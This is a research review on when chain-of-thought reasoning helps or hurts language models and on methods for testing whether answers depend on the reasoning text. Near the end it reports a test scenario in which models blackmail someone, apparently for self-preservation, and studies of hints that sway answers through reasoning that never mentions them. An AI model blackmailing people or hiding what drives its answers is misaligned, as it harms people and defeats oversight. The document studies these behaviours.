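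Baherwani and colleagues also found that the benefit of filler varied between models and was small compared with the gain from written reasoning on the same problems. In one multiplication test, filler still helped Qwen3-235B when the researchers stopped the filler positions from drawing on the question, so that gain cannot have come from extra work on the problem.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) used a "logit lens" to study DeepSeek-V3 as it solved small systems of equations. The lens translates the network's internal numbers at each layer into the token they would predict. Filler raised the model's accuracy from 31% to 61%. With filler, the intermediate values appeared at successive layers in the same order as in a single pass without filler, but spread across the filler positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote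 it down. Filler therefore seems to give a single pass more positions to compute in, while writing lets the model start a new pass from each result.

On graduate-level science questions, random tokens gave DeepSeek-V3.1 almost none of the gain that its own reasoning did. So on hard problems, most of the gain comes from the content of the reasoning. But on tests where reasoning adds only a few points, the gain may have little to do with content. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler raised accuracy on MMLU and ARC by up to 12.4 points, with larger gains for smaller models.

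### Several steps, but easy ones

Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning gave no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts in turn, and only a small gain on StrategyQA, so the number of steps is probably not all that matters. They suggest that the steps in StrategyQA are easy to carry out. A model may be able to do a few easy steps within its layers, without writing them out.

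Recent models can combine a few facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. But when the prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated both the tables and the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step questions. It had enough layers to follow four steps, so recalling the facts must have been part of the difficulty.

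The way a model learned the facts also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts and asked them two-step questions without allowing written steps. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. The number of steps was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

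### Recalling a single fact

The serial explanation fits recall of single facts least well, because recall requires no calculation. Reasoning can still help with it. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions. The model got 20.6% right with thinking off and about 28% with thinking on. It got 26.2% right when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The phrase helped less when it appeared only once, so part of the gain came from the extra length.

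The content of the reasoning mattered too, particularly when the researchers counted a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts was right. They extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking off. The model then solved considerably more questions than it did with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it failed to name the tenth king of Nepal when answering directly, but succeeded when the prompt listed the first nine. Later tokens again built on earlier ones, though the task involved no calculation.

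Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on questions labelled complex, but they had fewer than 100 such questions. By contrast, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more from thinking on FRAMES, whose questions need several facts, than on SimpleQA.

Estimates of how much thinking helps recall vary widely. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage preceding it. With thinking, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not reliably recall when answering directly. That range is probably somewhat too high because of regression to the mean, since the researchers selected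 facts that the models had failed to recall directly.

Over all questions, the benefit can be much smaller. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with thinking on and off and found an average gain of 2.3 points. Twelve pairs did not improve, largely because the models refused more often when thinking.

Training may also explain part of the contrast between calculation and recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already reasoned by default. The added phrase improved their recall slightly, by a little over 1 point for GPT-OSS-20B, but did not help on MATH. The paper hypothesizes that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had already taught the models to reason well about mathematics. If so, reasoning could become more useful for recall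 as developers train models to reason about facts.

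## Where does reasoning lower accuracy, or change answers that have no right or wrong?

Reasoning lowered accuracy slightly on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, and by 10 points or more on some other tasks, including some that standard benchmarks do not cover. Psychologists had already found tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, which helped researchers choose tasks to test on models.

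### Tasks on which thinking in words hurts people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) sorted these tasks into six types and chose one experiment to represent each. They generated at least 100 problems of each type and tested 2024 models with and without a chain of thought.

Reasoning sharply lowered accuracy on three of the six tasks. In a grammar task, the model is given 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and must decide whether a new string follows them too. Half of the new strings are valid strings with one letter replaced. In a face task, the model is shown a face and must find the same person among five candidates. All the faces fit the same description of age, hair, eye colour and so on, so describing those features doesn't help tell them apart.

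| Model | Grammar, direct answering | Grammar, chain of thought | Faces, direct answering | Faces, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |

Guessing would score 50% on the grammar task and 20% on the face task. Of eight models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not lose accuracy on the grammar task.

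The other large loss came from a task in which the model learned by trial and error which of two labels each of ten vehicles had. It guessed the labels, received feedback, and repeated the list until it got every label right or had made 15 passes. One feature of the vehicles predicted the label 80% of the time, and the licence plate identified each vehicle. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 with a chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 to 6.4, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5.

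The paper's best-known figure, a loss of 36.3 points on the grammar task, compares two different models. On 440 of the 4,400 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answering and o1-preview, a reasoning-trained model, scored 57.7%. The researchers could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so they could not measure its score without it. On the full set, the largest loss for a single model was GPT-4o's 23.1 points. GPT-4o's direct-answering score was unusually high on the 440 problems, 6.5 points above its score on the full set, or about four standard errors if the researchers drew the problems one at a time. In a further test that seems to have used the same 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 62.5% with a chain of thought. If the problems were the same, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score on them by about 31 points, and most of the 36-point gap may be due to reasoning.

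Chain of thought did not consistently lower models' accuracy on the other three tasks, though deliberation makes people worse at them. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. On one set of such statements, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9%, but lowered that of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 4 to 5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points at choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features. No model's accuracy changed significantly at judging how far to fill a cup so that it would spill at the same tilt as another, but the test had only 100 problems, so even an 8-point loss was not significant. Liu and colleagues had reasons to expect these results. Models are trained on a lot of formal logic, can reread a long list, and have no bodily experience of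 tilting a cup that words could interfere with.

To test whether using psychology to choose tasks had worked better than chance, the researchers drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons from the results of Sprague and colleagues. None showed as large an average loss as the researchers' own 50 comparisons. This test overstates the certainty because those 50 comparisons cover only six tasks, and different models' results on the same task are not independent. Even so, three large losses in six tasks is a far higher rate than on ordinary benchmarks.

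### One model with thinking on and off

Later studies have also found that turning on a thinking mode can lower accuracy. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B whether each of 800 strings of letters read the same forwards and backwards, as half of them did. The prompt contained zero, one or four examples, each consisting of a question and its answer.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference in points |
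|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% | +3.6 |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% | −8.0 |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 |

The drop in accuracy with four examples is well beyond chance. The published accuracies and odds ratio imply that thinking made 55 correct answers wrong and 2 wrong answers correct. In all 55 cases, the model failed to recognise a palindrome that it had identified without thinking, so thinking made it more inclined to answer "no". Every reply was readable, which rules out a parsing fault.

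Thinking helped this model with palindromes when the prompt had no examples, so it doesn't make the model worse at them in general. The model's best score with thinking, 95.5%, is about the same as its best without, 95.2%. The examples may have interfered with the thinking, perhaps by showing answers with no working. Comparing the length of the thoughts with and without examples would help test this. Larni and colleagues also caution that turning thinking on or off changes more than the reasoning text, including the template that formats the conversation.

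Gemma4-31B, the other model tested in both modes, did almost equally well with thinking on and off on four tasks, including palindromes, and scored close to the ceiling on all four.

### Working out what other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared models with and without reasoning on three tests of it. HiToM uses stories with deceptive characters and asks about beliefs up to four levels deep, such as what Ann thinks that Ben thinks. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. Reasoning changed accuracy by this many points:

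| Comparison | Same model? | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | Yes | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | Yes | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | No | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | No | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | No | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy on ToMATO and raised it on ToMBench in every comparison, so knowing that a task tests theory of mind is not enough to predict whether reasoning will help or hurt. Many of the differences are small, though. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 58.6% on HiToM in the main results but 52.5% in a separate experiment, so the setup alone can apparently change a score by 6 points.

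Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning makes models worse at the hardest questions. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest, and DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in replies of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But the researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 characters of English) wherever they could, so many of the long replies may have been cut off before the answer. That would also explain why Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when they stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. The losses on HiToM are weak evidence against reasoning until someone repeats the test with a much higher limit.

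In the same study, a short chain of thought *raised* accuracy on HiToM from 66.5% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 52.5% to 64.7% for Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave models psychological tests such as the Sally-Anne story, in which one character moves an object while another is away, and the reader must say where the absent character will look for it. They also wrote new stories with the kinds of small changes that had made GPT-3 fail. Reasoning models were more robust to these changes. The researchers attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably rather than to a new ability.

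The two studies are compatible, since a model can give steadier answers across versions of a simple story and still lose accuracy on long conversations. The evidence for robustness is limited, however, because Claude was the only model whose thinking the researchers could turn off completely. They also scored both answers and explanations, and took the explanations from a model's reasoning if it was displayed and from a follow-up question if it wasn't. That difference could account for part of the advantage in robustness.

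### What could make an answer worse?

One explanation for lower accuracy is that reasoning leads the model to abandon a correct first answer. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some questions about simple physics and on trick questions about the scope of a phrase. It attributes the harm to the model's first intuition sometimes being correct on those questions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which models were given a correct answer but set it aside and resumed thinking.

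The share of answers that change from right to wrong with thinking suggests how often reasoning could be overriding a correct first answer. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on 6,828 school science questions. With thinking, Qwen3-8B's answers changed from wrong to right on 10.9% of the questions and from right to wrong on 1.1%. For Hunyuan-7B, the figures were 20.5% and 7.5%. But a change from right to wrong between runs doesn't prove that the model abandoned a correct first answer. It may never have reached the right answer while thinking, or it may have been unlucky. Proving that reasoning overrode a correct answer requires finding that answer partway through the same run.

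There is better evidence that reasoning can lead a model to apply a rule to cases that are exceptions. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy on the vehicles levelled off at about 80%, the score it would get by relying on the feature that was right 80% of the time. With direct answering it reached 100% by the second or third pass, since the correct labels were already in the conversation and it only had to match the licence plates. When Liu and colleagues told the model to match the plates, it did as well with a chain of thought as with direct answering. The model could therefore solve the task by reasoning, but without that instruction it had focused on the wrong features.

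The same remedy, steering the model towards a more suitable way of reasoning, helped only a little on the grammar task and left accuracy far below that of direct answering. Liu and colleagues suggest that people generalise some statistical patterns better when they don't try to put them into words, and that people describe faces by single features although recognition depends more on how the features are arranged. These explanations come from research on people, and the experiments do not show that the same thing happens inside a model.

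Reasoning could also make a model more vulnerable to misleading material in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues added short pieces of background information to their science questions, some helpful, some irrelevant and some false. Qwen3-8B's accuracy changed as follows:

| Added information | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 96.2% | 9.9 |
| Two irrelevant pieces | 86.2% | 94.9% | 8.7 |
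| Two false pieces | 74.9% | 77.0% | 2.2 |

False information lowered the model's accuracy by 19 points with thinking on and 11 with it off. The fall was also larger in log-odds with thinking on (2.0 compared with 0.8), so the higher starting score doesn't fully explain the difference. Thinking still gave the higher score in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and added information; the exception was Hunyuan-7B with two false pieces, where it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. False information removed most of the benefit of thinking, while irrelevant information removed very little. The prompt presented the false information as fact, so it is debatable whether relying on it was an error.

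In systems that use tools, reasoning can change what the model does before it answers. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which thinking led a model to skip a calculation tool it needed, to search for confirmation of an assumption it had already made, or to conclude that a document was inaccessible without trying to open it. In the first two kinds of case, the same system succeeded or chose the right tool with thinking turned off. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often thinking has these effects.

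### Moral verdicts

Reasoning can also change a model's answers to questions that have no agreed answer, where accuracy can't be measured. Madur compared five models with thinking on and off on 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and the rationing of care in a pandemic. Each model judged every scenario three times in each mode, and Madur used the most common verdict. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism.

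| Model | Verdict changed | Ethical theory changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes are due to chance. Within a single mode, models gave inconsistent verdicts across the three runs on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. For a model that was inconsistent on seven, chance would change the majority verdict on about five scenarios in the worst case, where its verdicts on the unstable scenarios were effectively random. So the 8% and 9% for DeepSeek and Qwen probably reflect real effects in part, while the 1% is compatible with no real effect. The named theory was inconsistent on 4 to 22 scenarios, so chance could account for much of the last column. Differences between the models may also reflect how much each one reasoned.

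Madur also found that thinking increased agreement among the five models on the 21 scenarios where they had not all agreed without it. The average number of pairs of models that agreed, out of 10, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Some of that increase is probably regression to the mean, since Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them. Agreement across all 100 scenarios hardly changed, so it almost certainly fell a little on the other 79, where all 10 pairs had agreed without thinking.

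### Simulated survey respondents

Market researchers have begun to use language models to predict how particular people would answer a survey. Each prediction can be checked against the person's real answer, although no answer is right for everybody. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave three models information about 500 people from a long-running German survey and had them predict each person's answers to 183 other questions.

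Accuracy in this study gives partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Thinking changed each model's accuracy by 2 percentage points or less, averaged over the different ways of presenting the information. It had clearer effects on how the predictions varied from person to person. The correlation between predicted and real answers, which measures how well the model predicts who scores higher than whom, rose by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, and did not change significantly for Ministral 3. Without thinking, Gemma 4's predictions varied too little, with a spread 0.83 times that of the real answers. Thinking raised this to 0.93.

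Only the Gemma 4 result compares one model with itself. For the other two, Kinzinger and Hartmann used separately trained reasoning versions, so training may explain part of the change.

A small example shows how accuracy can stay the same while nearly every answer changes. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale:

| | Predictions | Accuracy | Mean | Spread compared with the real answers | Correlation |
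|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 70% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| With reasoning | 2, 1, 5, 3, 4 | 70% | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |

Reasoning changed four of the five predictions. Without reasoning, the model had no information about the individuals and predicted the middle of the scale for everyone, which scores fairly well. Kinzinger and Hartmann found the same effect when they withheld all personal information from Qwen 3, which still scored 65% to 66%.

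### Measuring a change in a whole distribution

To measure the effect of reasoning on a question with no right answer, an experimenter can ask it many times in each condition and compare the two distributions of answers. With pₐ and qₐ again as the shares of answer a without and with reasoning, the total variation distance is

D = ½ Σ |pₐ − qₐ|.

D is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the distribution of answers without reasoning to match the distribution with it. If a model approves of an action in 70% of runs without reasoning and 50% with it, D is 20 points.

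D ignores how far apart the answers are, which matters on a rating scale, where moving from 3 to 4 is a smaller change than moving from 3 to 5. For ordered answers one can instead use

W = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|,

where P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of answers at or below point k without and with reasoning. W is the average number of steps that answers must move. Suppose a model always answers 3 without reasoning and gives each answer from 1 to 5 equally often with it. The mean is 3 in both conditions, but D is 80 points and W is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2 steps.

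Neither distance can be negative, so chance pushes the estimates above zero even when reasoning has no effect. For example, if a yes-or-no question splits evenly with or without reasoning, 20 runs in each condition will give an average D of about 13 points. A permutation test allows for this. The experimenter pools the 40 answers, divides them at random into two groups of 20, calculates D, and repeats this thousands of times. The real D is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than nearly all of the random ones.

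The distance should be calculated for each question and then averaged, because pooling the answers first can hide changes. If reasoning moves a model from "yes" to "no" on one dilemma and from "no" to "yes" on another, the pooled answers are half "yes" in both conditions, so D is zero even though both verdicts changed. Averaging the two separate distances gives 100 points. With simulated respondents, the distance should be calculated for each combination of person and question. Averaging these distances within groups of similar questions gives a counterpart to the CATE for questions that have no right answer, but it measures only how much the answers changed, not whether they improved.

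## How can one test whether the answer depends on what the reasoning says?

A model may answer differently when it reasons because of what the reasoning says, because of the extra computation, or because the instructions are different. To test whether the content matters, researchers keep the question fixed, edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. Because outsiders cannot edit the raw reasoning of the leading commercial models, recent experiments mostly use open models.

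### Four ways to edit the reasoning

In one AQuA question, 30% of a population owns a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must calculate what share of the population owns at least four. It writes that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and picks that option.

The simplest edit is to cut the reasoning short after one sentence, then after two, and so on, and ask the model for its answer each time. If the answer stays the same, the sentences kept were enough to produce it, and if it changes, they were not, though a partial argument can also mislead the model.

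The experimenter can also insert a mistake into the reasoning, such as "24% of 30% is 6%", and ask for the answer immediately. A model that then answers 6% is relying on the text, but one that still answers 7.2% may have ignored the text or redone the calculation.

A third method is to alter one step, delete everything after it and let the model write the rest. Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the television problem. The model then calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%. This method shows whether an error spreads through the later steps. But the model can also correct the error in those steps, so an unchanged answer is even harder to interpret.

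Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether its wording carries information that a human reader would miss. It cannot show whether the meaning matters, because the meaning stays the same. Lanham and colleagues had a model that could not see the question reword the beginning of the reasoning, then let the original model finish. They did not reword the whole text because its last sentences nearly always state the answer. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all tasks, so hidden information in the wording probably did not explain the gains from reasoning.

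### Results on eight tasks

Later studies followed the approach of Lanham and colleagues, who gave eight multiple-choice tasks to a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences per sample. They read the final answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, so random sampling did not affect that step.

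They summarised the effect of the cuts in one number, the area over the curve. For each cut, they calculated how often the answer matched the one given after the full reasoning. They plotted this against the share of the text that remained, and the score is the area between the curve and the 100% line. Suppose the answers match 50% of the time with no reasoning, then 60%, 70%, 90% and 100% as each of four sentences is restored. The gaps are 50, 40, 30, 10 and 0 percentage points, and joining them with straight lines gives an area of 0.26. A score of 0 means the cuts never changed the answer. For each task, they averaged the scores for reasoning of different lengths, weighted by how common each length was.

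| Task | Score for cuts | Score for altered steps | Change in accuracy with reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

Removing all the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA and fewer than 10% on each of the three school science tasks at the bottom of the table. The tasks rank in almost the same order under both kinds of edit.

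Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between how much the answers relied on the reasoning text and how much the reasoning improved accuracy. The correlation across all eight tasks is about 0.7, but it falls to about −0.1 when AQuA is excluded.

Random variation in the reasoning could explain the result on LogiQA, where the model relied on its reasoning but gained almost no accuracy from it. If the model is unsure and its 100 samples of reasoning support different options, the final answers will also differ. The answer without reasoning is always the same, so it cannot match them all. The final answer then depends heavily on the content of the reasoning, even though the reasoning is no more likely to be right than a direct answer.

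### The line that states the answer

Reasoning often ends with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." A model can copy the number from that sentence without using the earlier steps. Changing the number there will then change the answer, but that isn't evidence that the model used the rest of the reasoning.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5-3B the worked solutions that come with GSM8K and put errors into the first, middle or last third. The model got 97% right with the original solutions and only 6% when it saw the question alone. Errors in the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, while errors in the last third cut it to 21%. Most of that drop seems to come from the sentence stating the answer rather than from the calculations near the end. When Garcia removed that sentence, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 76 before.

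He also combined correct and incorrect working with correct and incorrect final lines:

| | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong working | 95% | 2% |

The final line mattered far more than the working. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but in separate tests a 14-billion-parameter model followed a wrong final line 30% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter model only 1% of the time. Large models may therefore be much less prone to this error. People wrote the solutions, so the experiment shows how models read finished working. A model producing its own working may need every step to reach the final line.

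On AQuA, the model rarely gave its original answer until the last two sentences of its reasoning were restored. Those sentences probably contained both the end of the calculation and the stated answer, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to remove the stated answer from every version of the text before making any other edit.

### Direct and indirect effects

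Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a change in the question into a part that passes through the reasoning and a part that does not. Suppose the experimenter adds a hint that a professor thinks the answer is B. The hint can influence the answer directly, because the model still sees it when it answers, or indirectly, by changing the reasoning.

Write x for the original question and x_h for the question with the hint. Write c for the reasoning the model produces without the hint and c_h for the reasoning it produces with it. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer given that combination. The two effects, averaged over questions, are

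direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)],

indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)].

The direct effect of a hint is the change in the answer when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the old reasoning is replaced with the reasoning the hint produced. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the old reasoning and no hint, 20% when only the hint is added, 50% when only the reasoning is replaced, and 80% when both are changed. The direct effect is 10 percentage points, the indirect effect is 40, and the total effect is 70. The remaining 20 points appear only when the hint and the new reasoning occur together.

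In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava used these formulas to show that a hint can affect a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three tasks (OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy).

Which of the two effects was larger varied with the model and the kind of hint. For Gemma 3 4B, the direct effect was larger on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy. For Llama 3 8B, the indirect effect was larger on StrategyQA and OpenBookQA. The direct effect was usually larger when the answer appeared in a block of metadata, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested option. With the metadata hint, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode had a negative indirect effect, so its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

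The result has two weaknesses. The language model that checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions that people found, so some of the reasoning classed as not mentioning the hint probably did. Reasoning written under the hint may also end by stating the hinted answer, so putting it after the original question could raise that answer's probability simply because the model copies the last line.

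In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a design less open to both objections. They chose 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's hint had swayed a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each question, they hand-picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that reasoning, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they added sentences, so copying the last line cannot explain the whole effect.

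However, the gradual rise does not prove that the hint biased each step. The researchers selected reasoning that ended at the hinted answer, and any reasoning that ends at a given answer tends to make that answer more likely as more of it is restored. Comparing the hinted reasoning with unhinted reasoning that reached the same answer would show how much of the rise is due to the hint.

Mediation analysis also works without hints. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) altered the question itself, for example by replacing "Vulcan" with "Neptune" in "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" They measured how many points of accuracy a model lost when given the original question with reasoning about the altered one (the indirect effect), or the altered question with the original reasoning (the direct effect).

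| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On GSM8K, ChatGPT's answers depended almost entirely on the reasoning it was shown, while GPT-4's depended more on the question. When Paul and colleagues read GPT-4's replies, they found that it treated the altered steps they had supplied as incorrect and wrote correct ones. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 makes less use of written steps in arithmetic, since it still used the steps it wrote itself.

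### When an edit changes nothing

GPT-4's replies show why an unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning had no effect. Even an answer that depends completely on written reasoning will stay the same after the edit if the model can work out the answer again.

Reasoning-trained models are very good at recovering from edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine of them on mathematics, science and logic. They made one of seven edits at one of five points in a model's own reasoning, such as adding a wrong step, inventing a mathematical fact or pasting in a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then deleted the reasoning after that point and had the model continue from the edit eight times. In nearly all cases, most of the eight attempts reached the right answer, though the smallest model,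 with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse. The study used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so recovery was probably easier than it would be on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

The edits affected the reasoning even when they didn't change the answer, which suggests that the models were not ignoring their own text. Sentences expressing doubt, such as "Wait, that's not quite right", normally made up about 15% of the text. They became more frequent right after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. In eight of the nine models, the reasoning was also longer after a wrong step than after a correct step from another model.

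In another of their experiments, success depended mainly on which model finished the reasoning, which shows that the early text can matter little when the model is free to continue. They edited the reasoning 30% of the way through and had a different model finish it. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97% of the problems when it continued the 1.5-billion-parameter model's text, compared with 99% when it continued its own. The smaller model succeeded on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's text and 65% when it continued its own.

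Even when it cannot continue reasoning after an edit, a model can often recover because the reasoning repeats information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that edits to single steps revealed little, and attributes this to the model recovering the answer from other steps. Garcia likewise found that Qwen 2.5-3B needed the solution but no particular third of it. Once he had removed the final line, the model remained at least 89% accurate with errors in any one third, but it could answer only 6% of the questions with no solution.

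A model can restate a deleted idea later in its reasoning, so Macar and colleagues tried to remove ideas from the whole of the reasoning. They used a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. They deleted a sentence, had the model rewrite the text from that point, and repeated the rewrite if the same idea came back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rewrites, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Plans for the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. That larger effect is partly a result of the method, because reasoning in which a plan for blackmail never reappears is unlikely to end in blackmail.

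Two checks make an unchanged answer easier to interpret. The first, Garcia's control, is to ask the question without any reasoning. If the model still gives the same answer, many edits would have left it unchanged, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model relies on its reasoning. The second is to compare the answer the model gives immediately after the edit with the one it gives after continuing to reason. If the immediate answer is wrong and the later one is right, the model recomputed the answer.

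### Steps that were expected to matter

Researchers can also use signals from inside the network to predict which steps matter, then test the prediction by cutting steps. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with open models on seven benchmarks in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. After each step, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability that the model would give the correct answer. On some steps this probability jumped before the text had stated the answer. They called these steps "hidden reasoning" and expected cutting them to do the most harm. On other steps the probability barely changed although the reasoning continued, and they expected those steps to be padding.

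They compared cuts within the same piece of reasoning so that differences in question difficulty wouldn't affect the result. For each question, they cut the reasoning at the step of interest, one or two steps away from it, and at a random step, and had the model answer after each cut. The prediction about hidden reasoning failed. On 410 questions, accuracy after cutting at the step of interest was 4.6 points *higher* than after cutting at a nearby step, and 16.1 points higher than after cutting at a random step.

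Li and colleagues suggest that the text before the jump already contained enough for the model to work out the answer again. They then moved the cut to just after the jump on 73 questions, which raised accuracy by another 16 points. The jump may therefore have contributed to the answer, and the first test may have missed this because the model could rebuild the answer from the earlier text.

The supposed padding behaved more as expected, at least on some tasks. Cutting there instead of at a nearby step changed accuracy as follows:

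| Benchmark | Questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning) | 39 | +10.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, logical deduction | 400 | +8.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, shuffled objects | 325 | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 400 | +4.5 |
| MATH-500 | 363 | −0.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 161 | −0.6 |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | 400 | −4.5 |

The last three differences could be due to chance. The positive differences are weaker evidence of padding than they look, because the researchers always cut at the stable step where the probability of the correct answer was highest. A model is likely to answer correctly from that point whatever the step contains.

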